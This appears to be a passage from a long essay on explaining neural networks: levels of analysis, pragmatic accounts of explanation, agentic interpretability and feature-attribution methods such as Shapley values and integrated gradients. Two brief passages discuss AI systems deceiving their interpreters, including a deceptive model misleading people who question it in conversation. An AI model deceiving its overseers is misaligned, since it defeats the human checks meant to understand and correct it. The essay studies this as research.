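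On this view, many people can get the explanation they need by looking at the system's surroundings instead of its insides. Zednik illustrates this with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the enemy tanks on cloudy days, so the network classified those photographs correctly by recognising the weather instead of the tanks. A heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output, would probably have shown the clouds.

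Matching people to levels this neatly seems too strict. A regulator can spot discrimination in a heatmap or a list of important inputs only if the system uses a feature the regulator can recognise. If it combines a postcode, an age and a spending pattern into a stand-in for place of birth, somebody has to find that combination inside the model. Zednik expects such systems to learn their own categories, and imagines one that classes a past victim of a Ponzi scheme as "foolhardy". But he assigns the search for these categories to engineers. He also argues that European law entitles applicants to know why but not how, since the applicant owns the personal data and the company owns the processing. The Court of Justice's later ruling on credit scoring goes somewhat further, because it requires the company to describe the procedure it actually applied. Zednik allows for exceptions. For example,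 applicants may want to know where a company processes their data, because that decides which country's law applies.

Researchers also disagree about where the implementational level begins. Zednik reserves it for hardware, so finding the 44 units for k = 14 answers a "where" question only if those units sit in identifiable places on a chip. For He et al., identifying the neurons or attention heads behind a behaviour is already implementational. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include the weights and matrix multiplications as well as the chips. They place explanatory faithfulness at the algorithmic level, since it concerns whether the steps in the explanation match those in the network. Two papers that both claim an implementational explanation may therefore describe different things.

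### Using the levels together

He and colleagues want researchers to say which level a claim belongs to, and to use findings at one level to narrow the search at another. Knowing the task narrows the possible algorithms, as does knowing which algorithms the parts could run. With the modular addition network, the search began at the level of the parts, when one of the researchers noticed that the network's internal values rose and fell periodically. This pattern was easier to interpret because the researchers already knew the task, and angles are a natural way to represent numbers that wrap around.

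Their main example is deception by AI systems. At the computational level, researchers ask what would count as lying for such a system, and what purpose the lie serves in its overall behaviour. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the system represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how these combine to produce the output. At the implementational level, they ask whether particular layers or attention heads hold these representations. He and colleagues judged in 2024 that most interpretability research had gone into implementation and that the computational level was relatively underexplored. This is a practical problem because a researcher who finds a set of units that are active when a model says something false can't call it a mechanism for lying without an account of how lying differs from being mistaken.

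### A ladder of intentions

Dazeley and colleagues considered Marr's levels but chose not to use them, because they think those levels classify how a system reaches a decision, and they wanted to classify the explanations a system could give people in conversation. They took their own levels from the study of animal behaviour. For example, a vervet monkey that raises an alarm when it sees a snake may be reacting automatically, or it may be acting on its own belief or desire, or on a guess about what another animal will do.

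They illustrate the ladder with a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian:

- A reactive explanation covers the car's response to its immediate inputs: it did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle.
- A disposition explanation adds the car's goals and beliefs: it was staying in the right-hand lane because its exit was coming up.
- A social explanation adds its model of other people's states of mind: it predicted that the pedestrian would give way.
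- A cultural explanation adds what it takes others to expect of it: it had the right of way, and predicted that the pedestrian would expect it to keep going.

A further kind, the meta-explanation, describes how the system produced its explanation, so that people can check whether it is hiding the real reasons.

This ladder is compatible with Marr's levels, because each rung can be described at each of his levels. "It was staying in lane for the exit" states a goal, and an engineer could still ask which algorithm weighed that goal against the risk of a collision, and where that algorithm ran. Only the first rung applies to the modular addition network, because it has no goals that change from one sum to the next and no model of anyone else. Dazeley and colleagues consider it relatively meaningless to ask a simple predictor for its motives.

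The real accident behind their example shows that the explanation can lie outside the network's levels of abstraction. In a preliminary report, investigators found that Uber's car had detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact and had determined 1.3 seconds before it that emergency braking was necessary. But people had chosen not to enable emergency braking, in order to avoid erratic driving. An account of the car's perceptions, goals and expectations would miss this decisive choice.

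### Whether more detail is better

When a network has descriptions at several levels, the most detailed one may not explain the most. A famous argument for this view comes from Putnam (2010), in *Philosophy and our mental life*, an essay first published in 1975. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A rigid peg with a square end, slightly less than an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, somebody could deduce this from the position and motion of every particle in the peg and the board, but Putnam thinks the shapes explain it far better. The peg's diagonal is wider than the round hole, so the peg would not fit whatever rigid material it was made of. Putnam's larger aim was to defend the autonomy of mental life, the idea that we can explain it in its own terms whatever it is made of.

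This seems to be a problem for philosophers who explain things by their mechanisms, since a mechanism has endless details. Carl Craver and David Kaplan, who defend such explanations, reply that a complete explanation needs only the relevant details, meaning those that make a difference to what is being explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also grants that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving details out.

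The modular addition network largely supports Putnam. The circle explanation also broadly fits the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with other depths, primes and random starting weights, whichever frequencies those networks learned, whereas a list of 227,000 weights fits only one network. Leaving out the particular weights makes the explanation more general, so in one sense the shorter explanation contains more information.

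But which details are relevant depends on what is being explained. The 12,729 wave components of the network's output scores that lie outside the five frequencies are irrelevant to why it adds correctly, and removing them slightly improves the network, lowering its loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. An explanation of why the loss is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ therefore has to include them. Similarly, the network could still add if one of its frequencies were some other number instead of 14, but an engineer who is about to remove that frequency needs to know which it is. The shape of Putnam's peg explains whether it fits, but the grain of the wood would matter to explaining why the peg split under a hammer. Craver and Kaplan's rule handles all of these cases, and Putnam's preference for the higher level is right for many of them.

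The rule also reveals a gap in the explanation of individual units. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the modular addition algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which is fair, but 79 of the 512 MLP units do not closely follow a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues left these 79 unchanged when they replaced the others with formulas. In another test, they kept only the parts of the MLP's activity that feed the five frequencies, and the loss halved. So the useful contribution of the 79 units probably goes through those frequencies too, but how each unit contributes is still unexplained.

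Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can get important benefits without going down to individual weights. Their main case is a circuit for detecting curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour, and this one spans five layers and about 50,000 weights. Its discoverers describe it in a couple of sentences: simple filters turn into rough lines, which build lines and early curves, and these combine into curves. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow that description, and the new network responded to test images much as the original did. This is good evidence that the description kept the details that matter for detecting curves.

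It is an open question whether leaving out irrelevant details improves an explanation or only makes it easier to use. In these cases, it seems to improve the explanation. A complete list of weights does not show which weights could have been different without affecting the behaviour. Researchers had to find that out by experiment, and the shorter explanation includes what they found.

### When the parts do not reveal the whole

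Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that low-level explanations may be hard or impossible to turn into higher-level ones, though they think the problem can be overcome. They draw a comparison with physics, where it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. He et al. note that a rule such as "steer towards the average heading of your neighbours" helps to explain a flock of birds, but nobody would find it by studying one bird. They add that a complete map of a tiny worm's neurons and connections was not enough to explain its behaviour.

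In earlier analyses, networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this result to the way the networks were described. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply two of them by adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. When the researchers analysed a network in terms suited to multiplication, they found that its embedding used only a few frequencies and its units fell into clean groups, which showed that the network had turned multiplication into addition.

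The weights already contained this pattern, but seeing it required a fact about multiplication. Kästner and Crook are optimistic that such obstacles can be overcome, because scientists have often invented new concepts when the old ones did not fit. But modular multiplication is a favourable example, because mathematicians had the right concept long before anyone trained the network. Nobody has an equally exact theory of what a language model does when it gives advice.

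### When the model is only part of the system

An explanation of a model can be correct without explaining what the model's users see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model from the system built around it. A language model is a network that gives each possible next token a probability. The system may only add a rule for choosing a token, or it may include tools, search and several models. Their definition limits mechanistic interpretability to explaining models. They call this limit a historical accident and see room for a separate field that explains systems.

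Even the modular addition network needs a rule for choosing an answer, because it outputs only 113 scores. Picking the highest score nearly always gives the right answer, but drawing an answer at random, with only a slight preference for higher scores, often gives a wrong one, even though every step on the circles is the same. These errors come from the rule, which is not stored in the weights.

Tools widen the gap between explaining a network and explaining the system that contains it. Suppose a lender's system looks up each applicant's payment record in an outside database before it runs the loan network, and the database returns the record of someone else with the same name. "The record is not clean and there is no guarantor" correctly explains why the network refused, but the applicant has a clean record and needs to know about the database error. If a language model sends a sum to a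 calculator, its own addition circuits do not explain the answer, though other parts of the model may explain why it used the calculator.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect two kinds of system to be the hardest cases. In one, a feature inside the model only points to a process that happens elsewhere. The other is a group of interacting AI agents, which, like a market, may behave in ways that no single agent's mechanism explains. Kästner and Crook concede that knowing a model's mechanism will not allow anyone to predict all the effects of using it in society, but they still expect this knowledge to be a better guide to new situations than explanations of single outputs.

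## Explanations as answers to someone's question

Some philosophers treat an explanation as an answer to a question, so judging it requires knowing what the person asking wanted to find out. Suppose a loan network approves a woman with a high income and a clean record. It refuses her brother, who has a clean record but a low income, and her neighbour, who has a high income but a bad record. None of the three has a guarantor. "Why her and not her brother?" should be answered by citing income and "Why her and not her neighbour?" by citing payment records, even though both questions are about the same approval.

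Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a why-question carries a contrast, often unspoken. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) repeats his example of "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which can ask why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate the apple rather than something else, depending on which word is stressed. Van Fraassen also discussed a death on the road, which a doctor attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the bend. He concluded that the context determines which facts are relevant to an explanation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that, without limits on relevance, any fact could explain any other.

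Peter Gärdenfors gave a more definite test, also in 1980. A fact needs explaining when it surprises the listener, and an explanation is information that would have made the fact less surprising. For example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says she has just been in Rome. This is a good answer if Bob can infer that she was in the sun there, but a poor one if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, or if he already knew about the trip. Peter Achinstein uses the term "illocutionary evaluation" for judging an explanation by how well it works as an act of communication.

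Michael Strevens takes the opposite view, that explanatory facts exist apart from how people communicate them. He thinks philosophers should study communication only to see those facts more clearly, as astronomers study the atmosphere's distortion to see the stars more clearly. This view is appealing for neural networks because setting the unit h to 0 turns the woman's approval into a refusal, no matter who asks for the explanation.

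### What a listener learns from "because"

Harding and colleagues aim to make the communicative view precise. Their main example has the same structure as the loan rule: Alice gets a tan if she is in Rome and it is sunny there, or if she goes to a tanning salon. Suppose a broker knows the loan rule and hears that the network has approved an applicant, but knows nothing else about them. The applicant could be (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) or (1,1,1), where the digits stand for income, record and guarantor, in that order. These five cases are the broker's possible worlds, which we can assume are equally likely.

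The simplest listener in the model is the literal listener, who hears a message m, discards every world w in which m is false, and keeps the relative probabilities of the others:

P(w | m) ∝ P(w) × [1 if m is true in w, otherwise 0]

A "because" message is true only in worlds where the stated fact is an actual cause of the outcome, meaning that the fact holds and contributed to the outcome. A high income contributes nothing in (1,0,1) because the record is bad. In (1,1,1) it is a cause, even though the guarantor would have been enough, because the income would have made the difference without the guarantor.

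| Message | Worlds it leaves | What follows for certain |
|---|---|---|
| "Her income is high" | (1,0,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | only that the income is high |
| "Because her income is high" | (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | the record is clean too |
| "Because she has a guarantor" | (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,1) | only that there is a guarantor |

The broker can therefore infer something about the payment record from the answer about income, even though that answer doesn't mention it. Without the word "because", the broker couldn't make this inference. The answer about the guarantor rules out only one possible world.

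### How a speaker chooses

A helpful speaker knows the actual world w and picks the message with the highest value of U(m, w) − Cost(m), where

U(m, w) = Σₐ π(a | m) R(a, w)

Here π(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after hearing m, R(a, w) is how well that action turns out, and the cost covers the effort of saying and understanding the message.

Suppose the broker must guess which of the five worlds is the actual one, a correct guess earns one point, and the lender may give only one reason. If the applicant is (1,1,1), the lender could truthfully mention either the income or the guarantor. The literal listener would guess correctly with probability 1/2 after hearing about the income, but only 1/4 after hearing about the guarantor, so the lender mentions the income.

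A more sophisticated broker, the pragmatic listener, takes this choice into account. On hearing "because she has a guarantor", this broker reasons that the lender would have given a different answer if her income and record had been enough. That leaves (0,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1). In all three cases the network would have refused her without the guarantor, so the broker learns that she needed one, although the lender never said so.

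Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the pragmatic listener's result:

Goodness(m, w) = expected reward in w after hearing m − expected reward in w without it

Without an explanation, the broker guesses correctly with probability 1/5. For an applicant who is (0,0,1), the answer about the guarantor raises this probability to 1/3, so the answer's goodness is about 0.13. The same answer is also true for the applicant who is (1,1,1), but it leads the broker to rule out the actual world. The probability of a correct guess falls to zero and the answer's goodness is −0.2, which makes it worse than no explanation.

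A listener's prior knowledge can reverse which of two answers is more informative. If a broker already knows that the (1,1,1) applicant has a guarantor, "because her income is high" leaves only the correct world, whereas "because she has a guarantor" leaves a literal listener with the same four worlds as before. If the broker instead already knows about the high income and the clean record, mentioning the guarantor leaves only the correct world, and mentioning the income adds nothing.

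Good explanations usually mention something new, but the model does not require it. For example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. If Alice tells him "because you were late", she names a cause he already knew. He can still infer that the birthday was not a cause, since she would otherwise have mentioned it, so he knows what to apologise for.

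Two answers can also be equally informative but not equally useful. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. A neighbour who doesn't know what causes fires learns the same amount from either answer. But if he is thinking of replacing his own thatched roof, only the answer about thatch helps him decide.

Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to do. For these cases, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener has a general interest in being able to change the outcome. The listener picks one factor to change and scores according to how often the change would alter the result across ordinary cases. Suppose that nobody has a guarantor, so approval requires both a high income and a clean record, and that 20% of applicants have a high income and 90% have a clean record. Changing the income would alter the decision for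 the 90% with a clean record, but changing the record would alter it for only the 20% with a high income. The speaker should therefore mention the income, the rarer advantage. If either advantage were enough for approval, the figures would be 10% for income and 80% for the record, so the speaker should mention the record. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, who tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs both causes and the usual one when either is enough.

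### Useful information that explains nothing

A common objection to theories like Gärdenfors's is that information can make a fact less surprising without explaining it. In Salmon's example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knew what the pills do, but not that men cannot get pregnant, would find the outcome less surprising after learning that he took them, even though the pills do not explain it.

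The model of Harding and colleagues avoids this because it builds causation into the meaning of "because". The pills did not cause the man's failure to become pregnant, so "because he takes the pill" is false, even if it reassures the listener. A broker may find a loan approval less surprising on learning that the applicant lives in a wealthy street, since people there tend to have high incomes. But the loan network has no input for the street, so the street is not a cause of its output. Requiring explanations to name causes also answers Kitcher and Salmon's complaint about van Fraassen. The doctor, the barrister, the carriage-builder and the planner all name causes of the same death, but their audiences can use different causes.

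This concedes a good deal to Strevens. Whether the woman's income caused her approval does not depend on the broker. The broker's situation affects only which true answer is best. Separating whether an answer is true from whether it is best seems right for neural networks. Interventions can show that an answer is false, but for (1,1,1) they cannot show whether the income or the guarantor is the better answer, because both are true.

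Strevens could also point out that scientists look for explanations even when they are alone. Harding and colleagues reply that such a scientist wants to be able to answer a question from a hypothetical listener with similar goals. That may be so, but it is simpler to say that the scientist wants to know what causes what.

### When the listener lacks the concept

In these examples the speaker knows all the relevant facts and wants to help, and the listener already has a concept for everything the speaker mentions. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not yet cover explanations that introduce something the listener had never considered, though these are often the most useful. This is a common problem with neural networks, because a feature inside a network may not match any human concept.

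*Position* (Ayonrinde, 2025) argues that a good explanation of a network must be faithful to the model, understandable to the person interpreting it, and effectively communicated, and that mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on faithfulness and neglected the other two. For instance, a full trace of a large network's arithmetic is faithful, but nobody can understand it. Communication can fail even when an account is understandable. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) points out that an analyst and a recipient may read the same account with different assumptions, so whether the recipient has understood it should be checked by observation.

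An explanation can fail because the two sides use a word differently. A lender might call a record clean if it shows no missed payment in five years, while the applicant takes "clean" to mean no missed payment ever. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) therefore requires the model's concepts to have the same meanings as the user's, and the model to combine them only in ways the user can reason about. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) adds that concepts are always matched to a particular person's, since people differ in what they know. Only the concepts that appear in the explanations have to match, so for a classifier that sorts ripe apples from unripe ones, "red" may matter and "blue" may not.

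A speaker can adapt to the listener's concepts or try to teach new ones. Ayonrinde favours teaching, and describes interpretability as two-way communication between the model and the interpreter. He proposes two methods, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation, that use a model's internal representations to teach people new concepts.

### Explanations tuned to a listener

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, turned the speaker and the listener into neural networks. They started from a fixed image classifier. The speaker network receives the classifier's internal representation of an image and produces a short list of claims, such as "yellow belly: yes". The listener network sees only the claims and guesses which class the classifier chose. The training ranks alternative lists of claims u for an image x by the score

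fidelity(u, x) + α P_L(ŷ | u)

Fidelity measures how many of the claims are true of the image, with less credit for true denials, and P_L(ŷ | u) is the probability that the listener assigns to the classifier's prediction ŷ given the explanation u. A speaker trained with α = 0 is literal, meaning that it aims only to make true claims. The pragmatic speaker was trained with α = 0.2. Teneggi and colleagues also compared V-IP, an existing method that adds the most informative claim at each step.

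| Images | Classes | Claims per explanation | Listener accuracy: literal | V-IP | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13.5% | 26.2% | 52.8% |
| Everyday objects | 300 | 12 | 33.7% | 51.1% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 84.6% | not tested | 98.7% |

True claims alone are therefore a poor guide to what the classifier predicted. With longer lists of claims, V-IP overtook the pragmatic speaker on birds and objects.

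For the X-rays, Teneggi and colleagues also simulated a doctor who prefers medical terms and a patient who prefers everyday ones. The speaker adapted its vocabulary to each, and the listener's accuracy did not fall. Both listeners were neural networks with a built-in preference, so the experiment does not show whether real patients would understand the speaker's explanations.

In a study of birds, forty people learned to recognise five species and then had to identify birds from lists of claims, without seeing pictures. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For the American goldfinch, people got 6% right with the literal speaker's claims, which were true but left out that the bird is yellow. They got 52% right with the pragmatic speaker's claims, and 79% with those of a speaker tuned to avoid the bill, tail and shape, which most people find hard to judge. For Wilson's warbler, which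 is also yellow, people got only 36% right with the tuned speaker's claims, compared with 44% with the literal speaker's and 60% with the untuned pragmatic speaker's, apparently because the bill would have helped. Guessing an audience's preferences can backfire, and Teneggi and colleagues take the result as a reason to collect preferences from people.

The listener network identified every goldfinch from the pragmatic speaker's claims, while people identified about half, plausibly because the two networks learn together and can develop a shared code. The pragmatic speaker's lists varied less within each species than the birds' actual features do, and Teneggi and colleagues suggest that receiving the same description every time may help the listener. If so, a high score reflects both how well the two networks have adapted to each other and how much someone new to the claims would learn from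 them.

The method also doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the features in the claims. Fidelity compares the claims with the image, not with the classifier's internal steps, so a speaker could correctly mention a yellow belly that played no part in the prediction. On Harding and colleagues' view, such a claim helps the listener guess the outcome but may be no more of an explanation than the birth control pills. Teneggi and colleagues suggest restricting the claims to concepts shown to affect the classifier's predictions, but leave this for later work.

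### Teaching grandmasters a new concept

Researchers have long used chess to study concepts that a machine has and a person lacks. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) describes systems that tried to discover chess concepts and displayed board positions as examples. An expert might recognise one of these concepts as "Kings in opposition", which players already knew. The paper compares one-way explanation to a car that gives its speed as 212,085 furlongs per fortnight (about 79 miles per hour) and does nothing when the driver brakes.

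Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that strong players did not yet have. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations and searched for directions that used as few activations as possible. Two filters then reduced the list:

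- A concept had to be new, meaning that it carried information present in the activations from AlphaZero's games but missing from those for human games.
- It had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system with no prior knowledge of the concept could learn it and use it to solve a task.

Schut and colleagues used the remaining concepts to choose chess positions as puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where the fighting is (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves its queen back (Qc1) to regroup on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters found more of the moves that fit the concepts than before.

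This is encouraging evidence that people can learn something from a network's internals that nobody had put into words. But Schut and colleagues tested only four players, all among the best in the world, and relied on their ability to generalise from examples. Choosing AlphaZero's moves more often also does not prove that a player has the same concept as AlphaZero, because different ideas can lead to the same move. Behavioural tests of networks have the same weakness.

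### A model that explains itself in conversation

Unlike AlphaZero, which could not answer the grandmasters' questions, a language model can answer questions about itself. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using this ability in "agentic interpretability", where the model helps a person understand it through a multi-turn conversation. The model takes the initiative, keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and adapts its explanations to match. Kim and colleagues compare this to teaching, and imagine a language-model version of AlphaZero that finds the limit of a player's understanding and sets puzzles just beyond it.

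The conversational form matches how some researchers now define explanation in general. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to somebody's understanding, relative to a target group, a context and a goal. On this account, explaining usually takes several exchanges and continues until it meets the need that prompted it.

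The speaker in this conversation may not be as helpful as the model of Harding and colleagues assumes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviours of a deceptive one. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that inspect the internals directly. In 2025 they saw a window of opportunity for their approach, because most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception. For future research, they also suggest questioning a model while changing its internals, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see. They report no experiment that tests this idea.

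An honest model can still explain its own behavior incorrectly. Kim and colleagues grant that models do not know why they behave as they do, just as native speakers can rarely state the grammar they use. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 when it had in fact added through two parallel pathways. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the path the conversation takes, which makes results hard to reproduce and compare. Kim and colleagues treat this as a problem of evaluation, because the person's replies are part of the method. They suggest using language models in place of people during development, then testing at the end whether a person can predict the model's behavior. For instance, after a conversation about what the model considers a good answer, the person predicts which new answers the model would rate highly.

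This test shows whether the person has learned to predict the model, but someone with a false account of the model's internal steps could still pass it. Agentic interpretability therefore seems best suited to finding and teaching ideas, which researchers can then check by intervening on the model.

### Answering every kind of question

If explanations answer questions, a natural way to define a complete explanation is by the range of questions it answers. According to *Explanation for Whom?*, a developer and a regulator can study the same chart of important features and disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions. The paper proposes a single record of the decision that gives each legitimate question its own labelled answer and shows any disagreement between the answers.

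AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, give a mathematical version for image classifiers. They distinguish three kinds of question about a prediction P:

- The correlational question is "Why P?" For a photograph of a spoonbill, the answer highlights the bird's body and head.
- The counterfactual question is "What if not P?" For a photograph of a bullmastiff and a cat, the answer highlights the cat, which the network would have gone by if the dog had been absent.
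- The contrastive question is "Why P, rather than Q?" For a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, the answer highlights the neck, which lacks the flamingo's S-shape.

They call an explanation complete if it answers all of these questions for every class the network knows. Their argument starts from a classifier with two classes, P and Q. Let T_P be the features that the network uses to decide for P, let T_Q be those it uses for Q, and let the superscript c mark the features it does not use. Then

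1 = Pr(T_P | P) Pr(P) + Pr(T_Q | Q) Pr(Q) + Pr(T_Pᶜ | P) Pr(P) + Pr(T_Qᶜ | Q) Pr(Q)

They match the T_P term with the correlational answer, the T_Q term with the contrastive answer, and the remaining terms with the counterfactual answer. They conclude that the three answers together account for all the probability, since the terms add up to 1.

The equation is correct, but it does not support this conclusion, because the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1 whatever features are chosen. If T_P and T_Q both stood for "the application arrived on a Tuesday", the total would still be 1, but the explanation would be worthless.

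The empirical support is also thin. AlRegib and Prabhushankar apply three related heatmap methods to an image of underground rock layers. As evidence of completeness, they note that the three maps together highlight features across the whole image, but maps could do this without explaining how the network uses any part of it. They also cite work in which contrastive features made a classifier about 4% more robust to noise, which is evidence that the features are useful but not that the set of questions is complete.

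The loan rule allows a more direct test. The woman with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor can ask all three kinds of question:

- Why did the network approve me? Because your income is high and your record is clean.
- What if one of my facts had been different? With a low income or a bad record, it would have refused you. With a guarantor, it would still have approved you.
- Why did it approve me rather than refuse me? Because you have both a high income and a clean record, and without either one it would have refused you.

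These answers would all be the same for a lender who ignores guarantors and approves only people with a high income and a clean record. To tell the two lenders apart, she has to change two facts at once by asking about a low income together with a guarantor. If the counterfactual questions include every such combination, their answers list all eight decisions, and the other kinds of question add nothing about the network's behaviour. Otherwise, all three kinds of answer together can miss part of the rule.

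Even the full list of decisions would not show how the network reaches them, because a points system could produce the same list. An engineer who wants to know what unit h does therefore has to ask about the unit itself rather than about the decisions.

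## Feature scores that add up to the output

A list of every decision is complete because it covers every applicant. An older formal meaning of completeness concerns a single output and works like bookkeeping. A method gives each input feature a score for its contribution, and the explanation is complete if the scores add up to the amount that needs explaining. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define that amount as the difference between two outputs:

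a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Here F is the network, x is the input and aᵢ is the score of feature i. The baseline, x′, is an input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. The definition needs a baseline because crediting a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. We call this property additive completeness to distinguish it from other kinds of completeness.

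Additive completeness matters most when people use the output as a number, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. Gradients, the simplest scores, are not additively complete. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it raised the output to 1.

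### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory. Start from the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time. Each feature gets the change in output that its own switch causes. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. For the applicant (1,1,1) and the baseline (0,0,0), with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, this gives:

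| Order of switching | Income | Record | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, record, guarantor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Record, income, guarantor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other four orders | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all six | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Every order leads from the same refusal to the same approval, so its changes must add up to 1, and so must their average. The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

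where S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

SHAP, the popular tool built on this formula, usually averages over a dataset instead of using one baseline. Its scores then add up to the output minus the average output, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) explain in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

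### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the feature's gradient times its total change from x′ to x. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate along the whole line gives F(x) − F(x′), so the scores are complete.

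The method needs an output that changes continuously, so it does not work on a yes-or-no decision. We can apply it to the loan network's total, h + C, which goes from 0 to 2. Along the way, h stays at 0 until income and record both reach 1/2, and then it rises. Income and record therefore get 1/2 each and the guarantor gets 1, which are also the Shapley values for this total. The guarantor counts twice as much as income here but counted four times as much for the decision, so we have to state which output an explanation divides up.

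Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, using a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number 1/2. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result "somewhat subjective".

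The straight-line path is also a choice, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any other path would also preserve completeness. The 2017 paper argued that only the straight line always treats interchangeable features equally, but other researchers later found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that other sets of requirements do single out integrated gradients. Some of these sets include completeness, which is far too weak to single out a method on its own.

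### Moving the baseline

The baseline can change an explanation entirely. These are the Shapley values for the approval of (1,1,1), compared with four baselines:

| Baseline | Income | Record | Guarantor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all eight kinds of applicant | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 | 3/8 |

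In every row, the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline. With the baseline (0,0,1), all the scores are zero because the network also approves the baseline applicant, so there is no difference to divide. Someone who saw only the zeros might conclude that the guarantor was irrelevant.

A baseline works like the contrast in a why-question. The second row explains why the network approved her and not somebody with only a high income. The third row corresponds to a question with a false assumption, that the network approves only one of the two people, when it approves both. None of the rows is wrong, but a lender who can choose the baseline can partly control which facts appear to matter.

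Even with the baseline fixed, different rules can produce the same scores. If a lender's output were the sum of 1/6 of a point for a high income, 1/6 for a clean record and 2/3 for a guarantor, the first row would describe its output for (1,1,1) exactly. The scores therefore do not show that in the loan network income and record count only together, or that they form a sufficient set without the guarantor.

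### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive score for income from a complete and linear method does not justify concluding that a higher income would help, though people often read it that way. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

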